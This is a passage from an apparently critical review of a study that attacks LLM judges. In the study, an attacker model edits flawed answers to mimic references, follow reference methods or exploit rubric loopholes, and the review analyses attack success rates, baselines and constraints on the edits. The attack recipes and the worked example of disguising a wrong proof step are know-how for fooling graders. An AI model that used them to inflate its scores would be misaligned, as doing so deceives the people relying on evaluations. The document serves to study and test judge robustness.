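The rubric-based edit also hurts judges that have no rubric much less than the reference-based edit does, even though its prompt permits more changes to each answer. DeepSeek-V3 loses 2.04 points, and QwQ-32B loses nothing. Trivial facts and filler evidently sway these judges less than a closer resemblance to a DeepSeek-V3 answer. This is consistent with the suspicion that the reference-based edits carried over some real quality, but the judges may equally well prefer DeepSeek-V3's style.

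QwQ-32B comes closest to the pattern Li and colleagues were looking for. When it works alone, its accuracy is about the same on the edited answers (68.67%) as on the originals (68.62%), but it drops to 66.51% on the edited answers when the model has the rubric they were designed to exploit. A general preference for polished text can't explain this drop, because it would have lowered accuracy without the rubric too.

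### Which differences are too small to read

An accuracy of around 70% measured on 1,056 pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1056}} \approx 0.014$$

or about 1.4 percentage points. Half credit for ties makes it a little smaller. If two accuracies came from separate sets of pairs, their difference would have a standard error of about 2 points, and a swing, which combines four accuracies, would have one of nearly 3.

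The real errors are smaller than that, because the judge sees the same requests in every condition and a pair that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the others. How much smaller depends on how often individual verdicts change, which can't be worked out from averages. As a rough guide, differences of less than 2 points are too small to interpret, and those between 2 and 4 points are doubtful.

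By that guide, most of the differences that auxiliary information makes on attacked pairs are too small to interpret. With references, five of the six judges lose between 0.19 and 1.66 points, and only DeepSeek-R1's loss of 4.50 points stands out. With rubrics, four of the six differences are below 1 point, and the other two (2.16 for QwQ-32B and 2.21 for DeepSeek-R1) are doubtful. On the original pairs, references produce clear gains for DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B, doubtful gains for Qwen2.5-32B, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, and a gain too small to interpret for DeepSeek-R1, while rubrics produce no clear gains.

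All 12 changes on the attacked pairs are negative, which is some evidence of a real effect. If each sign were an independent coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. But the six judges scored the same edited answers, so an unlucky selection of pairs would shift all their results in the same direction. The results are good evidence that a reference stops helping once the weaker answer has been adapted to it, but the evidence that it does harm comes mainly from one judge.

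By contrast, the reference-based edit causes drops of 6.20 to 10.80 points when judges don't see a reference. These drops are larger than any plausible sampling error.

### Are reasoning models more vulnerable?

Li and colleagues report that declines are "over twice" as large for reasoning models as for general ones, citing 3.35 points for DeepSeek-R1 against 1.27 for DeepSeek-V3. These figures match the average loss of accuracy on attacked pairs when the judge gets the auxiliary information. DeepSeek-R1's 3.35 is the average of 4.50 points with references and 2.21 with rubrics.

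This measure ignores how much the information helped before the attack. DeepSeek-V3 went from a large gain with references to a small loss, and only the small loss enters the average. The swing includes both the gain and the loss. The next table compares the two measures, each averaged over references and rubrics, for the three pairs of related models.

| General model / reasoning model | Loss on attacked pairs | Swing |
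| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 0.5 / 1.7 | 1.7 / 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 1.3 / 3.4 | 3.9 / 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini / o4-mini | 0.2 / 0.6 | 3.4 / 2.2 |

The reasoning model does worse in all three pairs when measured by loss, but when measured by swing it does worse in one, about the same in another and better in the third. None of these gaps is large compared with the sampling error.

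Neither measure is clearly better. A narrowed gap in quality can show up as bias in the swing, as explained above, which is a reason to prefer the loss. But the loss compares judges that start from different points, and DeepSeek-R1's starting point depends heavily on the tie rule. The published figures for the other two rules cover only the original pairs, so they don't show whether DeepSeek-R1 would still stand out under those rules.

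Someone choosing a judge probably cares more about its accuracy after the attack than about how much of the damage came from the reference. On pairs with a reference-based edit, when the judges see the reference, the three reasoning models average 61.6% accuracy and the three general models 58.4%. With the rubric-based edit and a rubric, the averages are 69.0% and 64.8%. The reasoning models are still more accurate in both cases, although their lead under the reference attack comes mostly from o4-mini.

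Li and colleagues also compare robustness rates across domains. They find that reasoning models are more robust than general models on simple tasks but lose this advantage on complex ones, where they are often only as robust as general models or less so. Much of the time they found only a lost advantage, which is a weaker result than greater vulnerability.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of how people use rubrics with language models, repeats the stronger version of the claim, citing the study for the finding that "larger reasoning models are more vulnerable". ComplexEval-Basic doesn't support "larger", since QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B are the same size. It does support the claim that reasoning models lose more accuracy than the other models on attacked pairs when given references or rubrics, and DeepSeek-R1's result with references accounts for 40% of the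 reasoning models' total loss.

### Why the average is not a prevalence

Li and colleagues deliberately chose pairs on which the attack was likely to work. In a pilot, they attacked 40 pairs from each of RMB's 12 helpfulness domains and ranked the domains by how much accuracy changed. For the benchmark, they took 15% of the pairs from the four most affected domains, 10% from the next four, and four pairs from each of the rest.

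A domain the size of RMB's reasoning category, which has 1,235 pairs, would therefore contribute about 185 pairs if it ranked in the top group, 124 in the middle group and 4 in the bottom group. The four least affected domains together contribute 16 of the 1,056 pairs, or 1.5%, whereas any four domains in RMB hold at least 15% of its pairs.

This is a sensible way to collect examples of a bias, and Li and colleagues said their purpose was to make the biases observable. But it means the averages don't estimate how often such an edit would mislead a judge on RMB as a whole, let alone in ordinary use. If the pilot ranked the domains correctly, the averages overstate that rate. The ranking was probably rough, though, because an accuracy measured on 40 pairs has a standard error of about 7 points.

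The sampling also weakens the study's conclusion that bias grows with task complexity. Li and colleagues found the largest changes in accuracy in reasoning, code, translation and rewriting, and much smaller ones in classification and summarization. It isn't obvious that rewriting a text is more complex than summarizing one. In any domain that had only four pairs, a single reversed verdict moves accuracy by 25 percentage points, so a stable result there is little evidence that the judges were robust.

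## ComplexEval-Advanced: the same kind of edit in every answer

For the type-level attacks in ComplexEval-Advanced, Li and colleagues wrote a separate recipe for each suspected bias. They also replaced GPT-4o-mini, the attacker model in the Basic tier, with DeepSeek-R1, which is much more capable and is also one of the judges.

### Extracting a feature and working it in

The attack on item $j$ for bias $k$ has two steps:

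$$\phi_k^{(j)} = R_k(A_j), \qquad x_j' = \mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{TA}}\left(x_j, \phi_k^{(j)}\right)$$

In the first step, DeepSeek-R1 applies an extraction rule $R_k$ to the auxiliary information $A_j$ to produce a short description, $\phi_k^{(j)}$, of one kind of feature, such as the layout of a reference solution. In the second step, called Targeted Attack ($\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{TA}}$), it edits the original answer $x_j$ to include that feature, producing $x_j'$. The instructions for each step are the same for every item, and only the description varies.

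In the published mathematics instructions, the second step includes the description but not the reference itself. This makes it harder than in the Basic tier for the attacker model to accidentally copy correct content into a flawed answer. How much harder depends on how much of the solution the description contains, which is very little if it only notes the layout but a lot if it lists the theorems and key steps.

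### The five biases

- Format bias is a preference for answers that share the reference's surface features, such as its structure and key words.
- Solution fixation bias is a tendency to penalize valid answers because they take a different approach from the reference.
- Stereotype amplification bias occurs when auxiliary information, such as a character's background, triggers stereotypes that the judge already has.
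- Criteria loophole bias is a tendency to overlook whatever the rubric doesn't mention.
- Criteria entanglement bias is a halo effect, in which the judge gives similar scores on every criterion even if the answer is weaker on some of them.

Not all of the tests match these definitions. A direct test for solution fixation would give the judge a *valid* proof that uses a different method from the reference and check whether the judge marks it down. Li and colleagues instead move a flawed answer closer to the reference's method and check whether the judge becomes more lenient. A judge could easily have one of these faults without the other.

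The stereotype edit has a similar mismatch. The paper describes it as adding behaviour that fits a stereotype but contradicts the scene, while the published instructions call for behaviour that is plausible in the scene. It's not clear that a judge should object to that.

### One flawed proof through both steps

The mathematics items come from a benchmark of step-by-step solutions by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*. One of their published examples is easier than the Olympiad problems in ComplexEval, but it's a convenient illustration. The task is to find the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 for which $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. A small language model wrote this solution:

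1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. Therefore $\cos 568^\circ = \cos 208^\circ$.
3. Since $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$, we have $\cos 208^\circ = \cos(-28^\circ)$.
4. Since $\cos(-\theta) = \cos\theta$, this equals $\cos 28^\circ$.

The third step is wrong, because $\cos(180^\circ - \theta)$ is $-\cos\theta$. The right answer is 152, not 28.

Suppose the reference solution is the single line $\cos 568^\circ = \cos(568^\circ - 720^\circ) = \cos(-152^\circ) = \cos 152^\circ$. For the format attack, DeepSeek-R1 would first describe its style, perhaps as a chain of calculations with no commentary. It would then rewrite the four steps as bare equations. The third would still be $\cos 208^\circ = \cos(180^\circ - 208^\circ)$.

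For the solution fixation attack, it would instead describe the method of subtracting a multiple of 360° to get a negative angle and then dropping the minus sign. It would then present the flawed steps as an application of that method. The false equation would still be in the third step, but it might now look like part of the standard technique.

The judge has to name the earliest wrong step. If it names step 3 in the original solution but calls the edited solution correct, the attack has succeeded.

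### Where the 400 answers come from

Most of the auxiliary information in this tier existed before the study, unlike in the Basic tier.

The mathematics items have the best labels. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, gave them the reference solutions, and asked them to find the earliest error in each solution. They kept a solution only if three annotators agreed, adding a fourth and fifth when necessary, and discarded about 30%. Even these annotators often disagreed. Among the flawed solutions to OlympiadBench problems, probably the part that ComplexEval uses, the first three annotators all agreed only 52.8% of the time.

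Judges can't reliably find these errors by checking the final answer, because 32.2% of the OlympiadBench solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step.

The source of the creative writing items is less certain. Li and colleagues cite *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model generates five criteria for each writing request and the overall score is the average of five scores out of 10. But the ComplexEval appendix describes stories by different models, ranked by a vote of LLM judges, with manually designed criteria. The top-ranked stories serve as references.

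The one story in the appendix doesn't seem to fit WritingBench either. QwQ-32B gave it 5.1875 points, which is 83/16 and can't be an average of five whole numbers. The story also includes oddly specific details, such as a framed Napoleonic bee pin and a detour caused by a parade. *Lech Mazur Writing*, a page by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, describes a benchmark that fits better. Its rubric has 16 questions, and its stories must include ten assigned elements, among them an object and a method.

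If the stories do come from there, the 83% agreement with human preferences that Wu and colleagues report for their method is not evidence about the scores in ComplexEval.

The role-play items come from CoSER, a benchmark in which language models act out scenes from novels. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) says it covers 771 books and 17,966 characters. The reference for each scene is the novel's own dialogue. The judge lists flaws in the model's version on four dimensions: consistency with the original storyline, how human the characters seem, how faithful they are to the book, and the quality of the storyline. It rates the severity of each flaw, usually from 1 to 5. Each dimension starts at 100 points and loses points for flaws, according to *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026). *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks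 in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) adds that CoSER corrects the scores for conversation length, since longer conversations have more room for flaws.

Li and colleagues don't publish the number of items per domain. They took 20 stories from each of several models and name ten models, which would make 200 stories. That would leave about 100 items each for mathematics and role-play if those two domains are equal in size.

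### What counts as a successful attack

There are no labelled pairs in this tier, so Li and colleagues can't measure accuracy as they did in the Basic tier. They use the attack success rate (ASR), with a different rule for success in each domain. In mathematics, the judge must find the error in the original solution and then fail to find it in the edited one:

$$\mathrm{Win}_i = \mathbb{1}\left[L_i^{\text{orig}} = L_i^{*} \;\wedge\; L_i^{\text{adv}} \neq L_i^{*}\right]$$

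$L_i^{*}$ is the step that the annotators marked as the earliest error, and $L_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $L_i^{\text{adv}}$ are the steps that the judge names before and after the edit. In the other two domains, the score $S_i$ must rise by at least $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{Win}_i = \mathbb{1}\left[S_i^{\text{adv}} - S_i^{\text{orig}} \geq \beta\right]$$

where $\beta$ is 0.5 for creative writing and 10 for role-play. The attack success rate is then

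$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Win}_i$$

Li and colleagues define $N$ as the number of "attackable" samples but don't explain which samples those are. This matters for mathematics, because an attack can succeed only if the judge found the error before the attack. If $N$ includes every item, a judge that found 40% of the errors can't have an ASR above 0.40, so weak judges would look robust. If $N$ includes only the items that the judge got right, there is no such limit, but each judge is scored on a different set of items.

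The mathematics result is still the firmest of the three. Human experts located each error, and the edit is supposed to leave it in the same step, so the right verdict is known and doesn't change. But nobody knows what score an edited story deserves. The mathematics rule also doesn't require choosing a threshold.

This depends on DeepSeek-R1 following its instructions, and Li and colleagues don't report checking that it did. An accidental repair, or a new error in an earlier step, could also count as a successful attack.

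### Results before and after subtracting the baseline

The table gives the ASR for five judges, with the difference from the unattacked baseline in brackets. The published table has no results for o4-mini, the sixth judge in the Basic tier.

| Domain and edit | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B (reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics: none (baseline) | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
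| Mathematics: format | 0.55 (+0.47) | 0.40 (+0.13) | 0.31 (+0.16) | 0.27 (+0.16) | 0.32 (+0.24) |
| Mathematics: solution fixation | 0.48 (+0.40) | 0.44 (+0.17) | 0.41 (+0.26) | 0.47 (+0.36) | 0.36 (+0.28) |
| Writing: none (baseline) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Writing: format | 0.12 (+0.08) | 0.19 (+0.04) | 0.20 (+0.13) | 0.28 (+0.09) | 0.22 (+0.14) |
| Writing: solution fixation | 0.19 (+0.15) | 0.45 (+0.30) | 0.44 (+0.37) | 0.52 (+0.33) | 0.53 (+0.45) |
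| Writing: criteria loophole | 0.15 (+0.11) | 0.27 (+0.12) | 0.15 (+0.08) | 0.29 (+0.10) | 0.18 (+0.10) |
| Writing: criteria entanglement | 0.19 (+0.15) | 0.29 (+0.14) | 0.22 (+0.15) | 0.38 (+0.19) | 0.34 (+0.26) |
| Role-play: none (baseline) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Role-play: format | 0.12 (−0.03) | 0.14 (−0.01) | 0.12 (+0.08) | 0.33 (+0.18) | 0.30 (+0.17) |
| Role-play: solution fixation | 0.10 (−0.05) | 0.22 (+0.07) | 0.17 (+0.13) | 0.45 (+0.30) | 0.43 (+0.30) |
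| Role-play: stereotype amplification | 0.17 (+0.02) | 0.18 (+0.03) | 0.07 (+0.03) | 0.18 (+0.03) | 0.20 (+0.07) |
| Role-play: criteria loophole | 0.16 (+0.01) | 0.14 (−0.01) | 0.02 (−0.02) | 0.30 (+0.15) | 0.25 (+0.12) |
| Role-play: criteria entanglement | 0.09 (−0.06) | 0.17 (+0.02) | 0.15 (+0.11) | 0.28 (+0.13) | 0.21 (+0.08) |

Li and colleagues discuss the raw rates, which can considerably overstate the effect of the edits because they don't account for the baseline. The format attack in mathematics has high raw success rates on both GPT-4o-mini (0.55) and Qwen2.5-32B (0.40). Qwen2.5-32B's baseline is 0.27, so about two thirds of its "successes" would probably have happened without an edit, compared with about one in seven for GPT-4o-mini.

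The effect of the stereotype attack nearly disappears. QwQ-32B's rate is 0.18 with the attack and 0.15 without it, and no judge has a gap above 0.07. With about 100 items, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so none of these gaps clearly differs from zero. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that this bias "strongly affects both reasoning and general models".

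It's also unclear how Li and colleagues obtained the baseline. In the table's caption, they write only that it "represents non-attacked baseline samples". The success rules require two verdicts per item, so presumably each judge graded the same unedited answer twice. They don't give the temperature or the number of repeats, or explain whether the judge had the reference and rubric in both runs. If it had them only in the second, the baseline would include the effect of adding them as well as noise.

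Even on the natural reading, the baseline corrects only for noise, not for the effect of rewording. GPT-4o-mini may stop detecting the error after any change in wording.

A control could keep the same procedure but have DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each flawed proof in the style of the official solution to a different problem. If the judge missed just as many errors, the proof's resemblance to the official solution to its own problem would not be the cause.

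Li and colleagues report results for judges working without the auxiliary information in the Basic tier, but not in the Advanced tier. A high ASR in the Advanced tier therefore shows that the edit works, but not that the judge would have resisted it without that information.

### How far the scores move

In creative writing, solution fixation has the largest gap for four of the five judges, and it ties with entanglement for GPT-4o-mini. Rates of around 0.5 may reflect small score increases, because an attack needs to raise the score by only half a point out of 10 to succeed, and the paper doesn't report the average rise.

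One can estimate it by assuming that the difference between two scores for the same answer follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the edit adds a constant $\delta$ to this difference, then

$$\text{baseline} = \Phi\left(\frac{-\beta}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta - \beta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The baseline gives $\sigma$, and the ASR then gives $\delta$. For DeepSeek-R1, a baseline of 0.08 and an ASR of 0.53 imply an average rise of about 0.53 points. For GPT-4o-mini, the estimate is about 0.25.

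These figures are rough because an edit won't raise every story's score by the same amount. In the published example, QwQ-32B's score rose by 1.625 points after DeepSeek-R1 added new details from the reference to the characters and plot. This edit changed much more than surface features, so some of the rise may reflect a real change in quality.

Half a point could still matter a lot if the judge is ranking models with close averages, but it matters less if the judge only has to separate good stories from bad ones.

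### Role-play and the missing loophole

Most of the role-play edits barely affect the general models. After subtracting the baseline, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-32B have gaps between −0.06 and 0.07. The 10-point threshold doesn't seem to be the reason, because unedited role-play answers pass it about as often as unedited stories pass theirs (12% on average, compared with 11%).

The reasoning models react much more, especially to solution fixation, where both have a gap of 0.30. For this attack, DeepSeek-R1 picks two to four key events from the novel's dialogue and works them into the model's version. It's doubtful that the resulting rise is a bias, because CoSER's rubric penalizes characters for reacting differently than in the original. Moving a scene closer to the novel may therefore remove faults that the judge is supposed to count.

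Li and colleagues publish part of a judge's reasoning as evidence that judges depend too heavily on references. Grading a scene between Katniss and President Snow from *The Hunger Games*, the judge records a flaw of severity 4 because Katniss asks questions, whereas she hardly speaks in the original. The prompt included a warning that references might contain errors. But under the rubric, reactions that contrast with the original explicitly count as flaws, so this judge may be following its instructions.

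The loophole attack in role-play is an exception to the type-level design. Li and colleagues couldn't find one weakness in CoSER's rubric that they could exploit in every scene, so they used an instance-level attack, in which DeepSeek-R1 reads the rubric and one dialogue and looks for small changes that would raise that dialogue's score. It may cut a repetition in one scene and add a hint of hidden motive in another.

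This exception makes the loophole results hard to compare across domains. The paper calls the bias in role-play negligible and attributes this to the rubric, which has the judge deduct points for specific flaws instead of giving an overall impression. The general models' results fit that explanation, with gaps from −0.02 to 0.01 even under the instance-level attack, which Li and colleagues considered more powerful. But the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 have gaps of 0.15 and 0.12 in role-play, compared with 0.10 each in creative writing. Either the rubric doesn't protect reasoning models or the stronger attack offset its protection. Running the instance-level attack on the stories too would help settle this.

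### General and reasoning models

The format attack in mathematics is the clearest exception to Li and colleagues' claim that reasoning models are more susceptible. The three general models average an ASR of 0.42, and the two reasoning models average 0.30. GPT-4o-mini accounts for most of this difference. Qwen2.5-32B also has a higher rate than QwQ-32B (0.40 against 0.27), but its baseline is higher too, and after subtracting the baselines the two are about level, at 0.13 and 0.16.

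Comparisons between related models support the conclusion more strongly here than in the Basic tier. With the baseline subtracted, QwQ-32B has a larger gap than Qwen2.5-32B in nine of the 11 combinations of domain and edit, and DeepSeek-R1 has a larger gap than DeepSeek-V3 in ten. The largest differences are in role-play, but some of the others are tiny, and the combinations aren't independent because they share judges and baselines.

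DeepSeek-R1 might be lenient towards edits it wrote itself, but this can't explain why QwQ-32B reacts almost identically to the format and solution fixation edits in role-play. Li and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning make a judge depend more on the reference. Reasoning models may also apply CoSER's rubric more thoroughly, including the part that rewards similarity to the novel. If so, they would look more biased because they were doing their assigned job better.

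### Scoring one dimension at a time

CoSER's judges go through an answer separately for each dimension instead of scoring all the dimensions in one pass, and Li and colleagues think this is why entanglement is weaker in role-play than in creative writing. The gap is smaller in role-play for all five judges. For DeepSeek-R1, it is 0.08 in role-play and 0.26 in creative writing. But the two domains also have different rubrics, edits and success rules, any of which could be responsible. The entanglement edit in role-play is also meant to make real improvements, such as removing contradictions, so a higher score isn't necessarily a halo effect.

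Li and colleagues tested separate scoring more directly by comparing the number of flaws the judge reported with the true number. They used role-play dialogues with up to 20 distinct flaws, each tied to a specific criterion. When the judge scored every dimension at once, it never reported more than about 15 flaws, however many there were. Li and colleagues call this the attention limit phenomenon.

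Scoring each dimension separately removed the ceiling, but the judge now reported one or two flaws on a dimension even when there were none. Because each flaw lowers the score, a perfect dialogue would lose points on any dimension where this happened. If it happened on all four, the judge would report four to eight nonexistent flaws.

Separate scoring therefore seems better suited to poor answers, where a judge might otherwise stop counting, than to very good ones, where the invented flaws could hide real differences. It also requires four passes over the same dialogue, one for each dimension. The experiment doesn't show whether separate scoring reduces entanglement, because the dialogues weren't edited to improve only one dimension. Testing that would require the same judge to score the same edited stories both separately and together.

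## Limits that keep an edit from changing the answer's quality

An attack on a judge is a fair test only if the edited answer deserves the same verdict as the original. To ensure this, ComplexEval relies almost entirely on the attacker models following instructions that limit what they may change. Whether limits like these work depends on what they are meant to preserve, which could be the answer's meaning, its correctness or its quality ranking.

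### Meaning, correctness and quality order

An edit preserves meaning if the answer makes the same claims afterwards. It preserves correctness if no claim changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It preserves quality order if the better answer in a pair is still better.

Suppose someone asks why bread dough rises, and a judge compares two answers:

- Answer A: "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. The stretchy gluten traps this gas, so the dough swells."
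- Answer B: "It's the yeast, which makes gas, carbon dioxide, out of sugar, and then the gluten, because it stretches, that's what it gets trapped in."

Both answers are correct and make much the same claims, but A is easier to read. An attacker model then rewrites B as "Yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide, which gets trapped in the stretchy gluten." B is still correct and its meaning hasn't changed. But it is now about as good as A, and some readers would prefer it for being shorter, so a judge that switches to B isn't showing a bias.

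An edit can also change an answer's meaning and correctness without changing which answer is better. The original B was already the worse answer, so it stays worse if the attacker model adds the false claim that yeast is a plant. A judge that switches to B after this edit has made a new mistake.

A test that uses pairs of answers needs to preserve their quality order, and preserving meaning is only an indirect way of doing that. ComplexEval-Advanced uses single answers, so an edited story must instead be no better than the original, and an edited proof must keep its earliest error in the same step.

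Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) note in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that attacks on text classifiers often preserve meaning in order to preserve the correct label. Their counterexample is the task of telling Modern English from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The problem is much more common with LLM judges than with most classifiers, because judges usually grade how an answer is written as well as what it claims.

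### The limits in ComplexEval

Li and colleagues describe their attacks as "strictly constrained" to avoid disrupting the original meaning. The constraints are sentences in the attacker model's prompt. The first two rows of the table come from the published prompts for open questions.

| Edit | How much may change | What must stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, reference-based | At most three separate changes | More than 70% of the factual content, and the answer's correctness and completeness |
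| Basic, rubric-based | At most three substantive and five cosmetic changes | More than 80% of the weak content, with no genuine improvement |
| Mathematics | No stated limit | Every error, in its original step |
| Role-play: format, solution fixation, loophole | Length may grow by about 5% to 10% | Nearly all of the text apart from the additions |
| Role-play: stereotype | 5% to 10% of the content | The rest of the dialogue |
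| Role-play: entanglement | Length may grow by 5% to 10% | More than 90% of the wording, and quality on three of the four dimensions |

They publish no instructions for editing stories.

Some of these limits conflict. In the rubric-based edit, GPT-4o-mini must not make any genuine improvement, but it may remove almost a fifth of the weak content and has to add one or two correct facts. Even a trivial fact can genuinely improve an incomplete answer. In the reference-based edit, the model must leave the facts unchanged, but it has to keep only 70% of the factual content.

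Limits on the amount of change also allow small edits that greatly affect an answer's correctness. The third step of the flawed cosine solution uses the false identity $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$ to get $\cos 208^\circ = \cos(-28^\circ)$. Adding a minus sign in front of each right-hand side would make this step correct and move the earliest error to step 4. A judge that then named step 4 would be right, but under ComplexEval's rule the attack would count as a success. The instruction to keep errors in their original steps forbids this edit, whereas a limit of three changes or 10% growth would allow it.

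Li and colleagues report no test of whether the attacker models stayed within any of these limits. A program could easily check some of them by comparing the lengths of the two texts or counting how many of the original words remain, but a reader has to judge whether an answer has improved.

### The design-studio story

Li and colleagues publish only one edited story in full, and it shows how much an edit can change. In the original, a parade forces a traveller to detour to a design studio. The traveller notices a framed bee pin on the wall, and the landlord talks about adapting to change. The traveller learns to see endings as beginnings and leaves with new courage.

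The edited version comes from the solution fixation attack, in which DeepSeek-R1 works key plot events into the story. The landlord now has a name, Thale, and the traveller has become a troubled woman carrying a blank journal. Thale suggests that she write an ending in which she embraces silence instead of surrender. She fills the journal, the room brightens, and she leaves in better spirits. The story grows by roughly 20%, from about 465 words to 556. QwQ-32B's score rises from 5.19 to 6.81, more than three times the half-point increase that counts as a successful attack.

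Li and colleagues think the edit made the story worse. They describe the woman's troubles as "forced pathos", find Thale's advice too explicit for a story that had relied on suggestion, and think the glowing room detracts from the original's air of mystery. They conclude that QwQ-32B rewarded the story for meeting checklist items such as an explicit emotional arc and visible character growth.

A reader could easily prefer the edited version, though. The original traveller has no particular problem and changes mainly because the landlord recommends it. The woman in the edited version arrives with a problem, makes a choice and acts on it, which is a fairly ordinary reason to prefer a story. The original also wasn't especially subtle, since the landlord explains what the bee symbolizes and the last sentence states the moral.

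The edit introduces a continuity error that Li and colleagues don't mention. The woman leaves the studio in one paragraph and says goodbye to Thale in the next. This gives some support to their reading, because a careful judge should lower the score somewhat for it. Whether the error outweighs the stronger plot is a matter of taste, and Li and colleagues report only their own opinions. The story is therefore weak evidence that the higher score was a mistake.

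It is also odd that they attribute the higher score to a bias induced by the rubric, since they classify solution fixation as a bias induced by the reference. If the rubric rewards character growth, QwQ-32B might have raised the score just as much without seeing the reference. In that case, the example would not show that the judge fixated on the reference's plot.

Adding the reference's key events to a weaker story is generally risky because it could improve the story. The reference is the top-ranked story, and it probably ranked so high partly because of its plot. The risk is smaller in mathematics, because mentioning the theorems in the official solution doesn't make a false equation true.

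### An edit that makes a real improvement

For criteria entanglement in role-play, DeepSeek-R1 has to improve the dialogue's storyline quality by cutting repetition, smoothing the progression and removing contradictions. The edit must not affect the other three dimensions of CoSER's rubric.

The success rule uses a single score per answer, so a judge could raise only the storyline score, as it should, and still count as fooled if the rise was large enough. The test would be a sensible way to detect a halo effect if it looked at the other three dimensions separately, because a judge that raised all four scores after an improvement on one would be showing that effect.

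A better measure would leave out the dimension that the edit improves:

$$H = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d \in D} \left(S_d^{\text{adv}} - S_d^{\text{orig}}\right)$$

Here $D$ contains the three protected dimensions, and $S_d^{\text{orig}}$ and $S_d^{\text{adv}}$ are the judge's scores on dimension $d$ before and after the edit. A judge with no halo effect would average about zero on $H$, however much it rewarded the improved storyline.

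Low success rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 0.09 with the entanglement edit, compared with 0.15 on the unedited dialogue. This may be because the halo effect didn't affect the model's judgment, or because the model didn't detect that the dialogue had improved.

Even $H$ would need some care because the dimensions overlap. A character who stops repeating the same phrase improves the storyline but also seems less rigid, which is part of being human-like. And if a character's reaction contrasts with the one in the novel, the rubric requires the judge to record the flaw under both storyline consistency and faithfulness to the characters.

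### Edits that leave the content words alone

One alternative is to allow only edits that should be harmless by construction. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), Ryu, Lee and colleagues used simple programs instead of an attacker model. The programs introduce typos, use informal spellings or drop punctuation, but never add, remove or reorder content words.

The judges in this study measured social bias in answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was also one of the four judges. A typical question names two employees on a double shift, says that one was exhausted by noon without indicating which, and asks who lacked stamina. The judge reads an answer and decides whether it supports the first person, the second or neither. Ryu and colleagues count a change from "neither" to one of the two people as fabricated bias, and the reverse as erased bias. They used 3,822 answers, and the table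 shows how many verdicts changed in each way after typos in about 30% of the words. It leaves out switches from one person to the other.

| Judge | From neither to one person | From one person to neither |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

The typos turned about 11% of Llama's "neither" verdicts into a choice of one person, but only about 0.1% of its other verdicts into "neither". Llama's starting point doesn't explain this imbalance, since about 55% of its verdicts on the clean answers were "neither". Chance could explain the small difference between GPT-5.4's two figures. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to take in the whole answer to conclude that it supports neither person, whereas a single legible fragment can be enough to suggest one of them.

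Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't recheck the labels after adding noise or ask people whether the meaning had survived. Rules that don't target content words can still damage them. With all three kinds of noise at full strength, "Debra Reeves" becomes "dwbraaa reevse", and much of the sentence around the name is barely legible. They treat this as an extreme case, but a single slip to a neighbouring key can also turn "not" into "nor".

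The stronger judges provide a rough check on how often typos changed an answer's meaning. Gemma and GPT-5.4 read the same misspelled answers as Llama but changed only 1.2% and 1.7% of their verdicts, compared with Llama's 10.7%. If the typos had changed the meaning of many answers, the stronger judges should have changed more verdicts, so changes in meaning probably don't account for much of Llama's rate. This argument is weaker for heavy noise, where even a good reader might have to guess.

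An edit that doesn't affect an answer's quality by one judge's criteria may affect it by another's. Spelling has no bearing on which employee an answer supports, but ComplexEval's rubric for open questions gives 10% of the weight to language, so an answer full of typos would deserve a lower score. Typos also can't make a flawed proof resemble the official solution. Testing whether a judge is biased by that resemblance requires edits that change more than spelling, and someone then has to check what those edits changed.

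### Measuring what an edit changed

Tran (2026), in *perturber*, tested whether the edits in a software library of 68 preserve meaning. The edits apply to questions and other prompts for language models, not to answers that a judge would grade. They range from doubled spaces to paraphrases written by a language model. Tran had Llama-3.3-70B decide whether the original and edited texts in each of 313 pairs had the same meaning.

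Tran also calculated the edit distance for each pair, which is based on the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Two nearly identical texts will usually have the same meaning, so the distance helps show whether an edit preserved the meaning only because it changed very little. For the paraphrases and other rewrites by a language model, the median distance was as high as 0.52, so the texts had changed substantially.

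A common alternative is cosine similarity. A model first converts each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and the similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. Tran decided against using it as the second measure because it partly tracked Llama's verdicts (a rank correlation of 0.57). Edit distance had a weaker correlation of −0.37. Tran calls this nearly independent, which is a bit generous, but it does carry more separate information.

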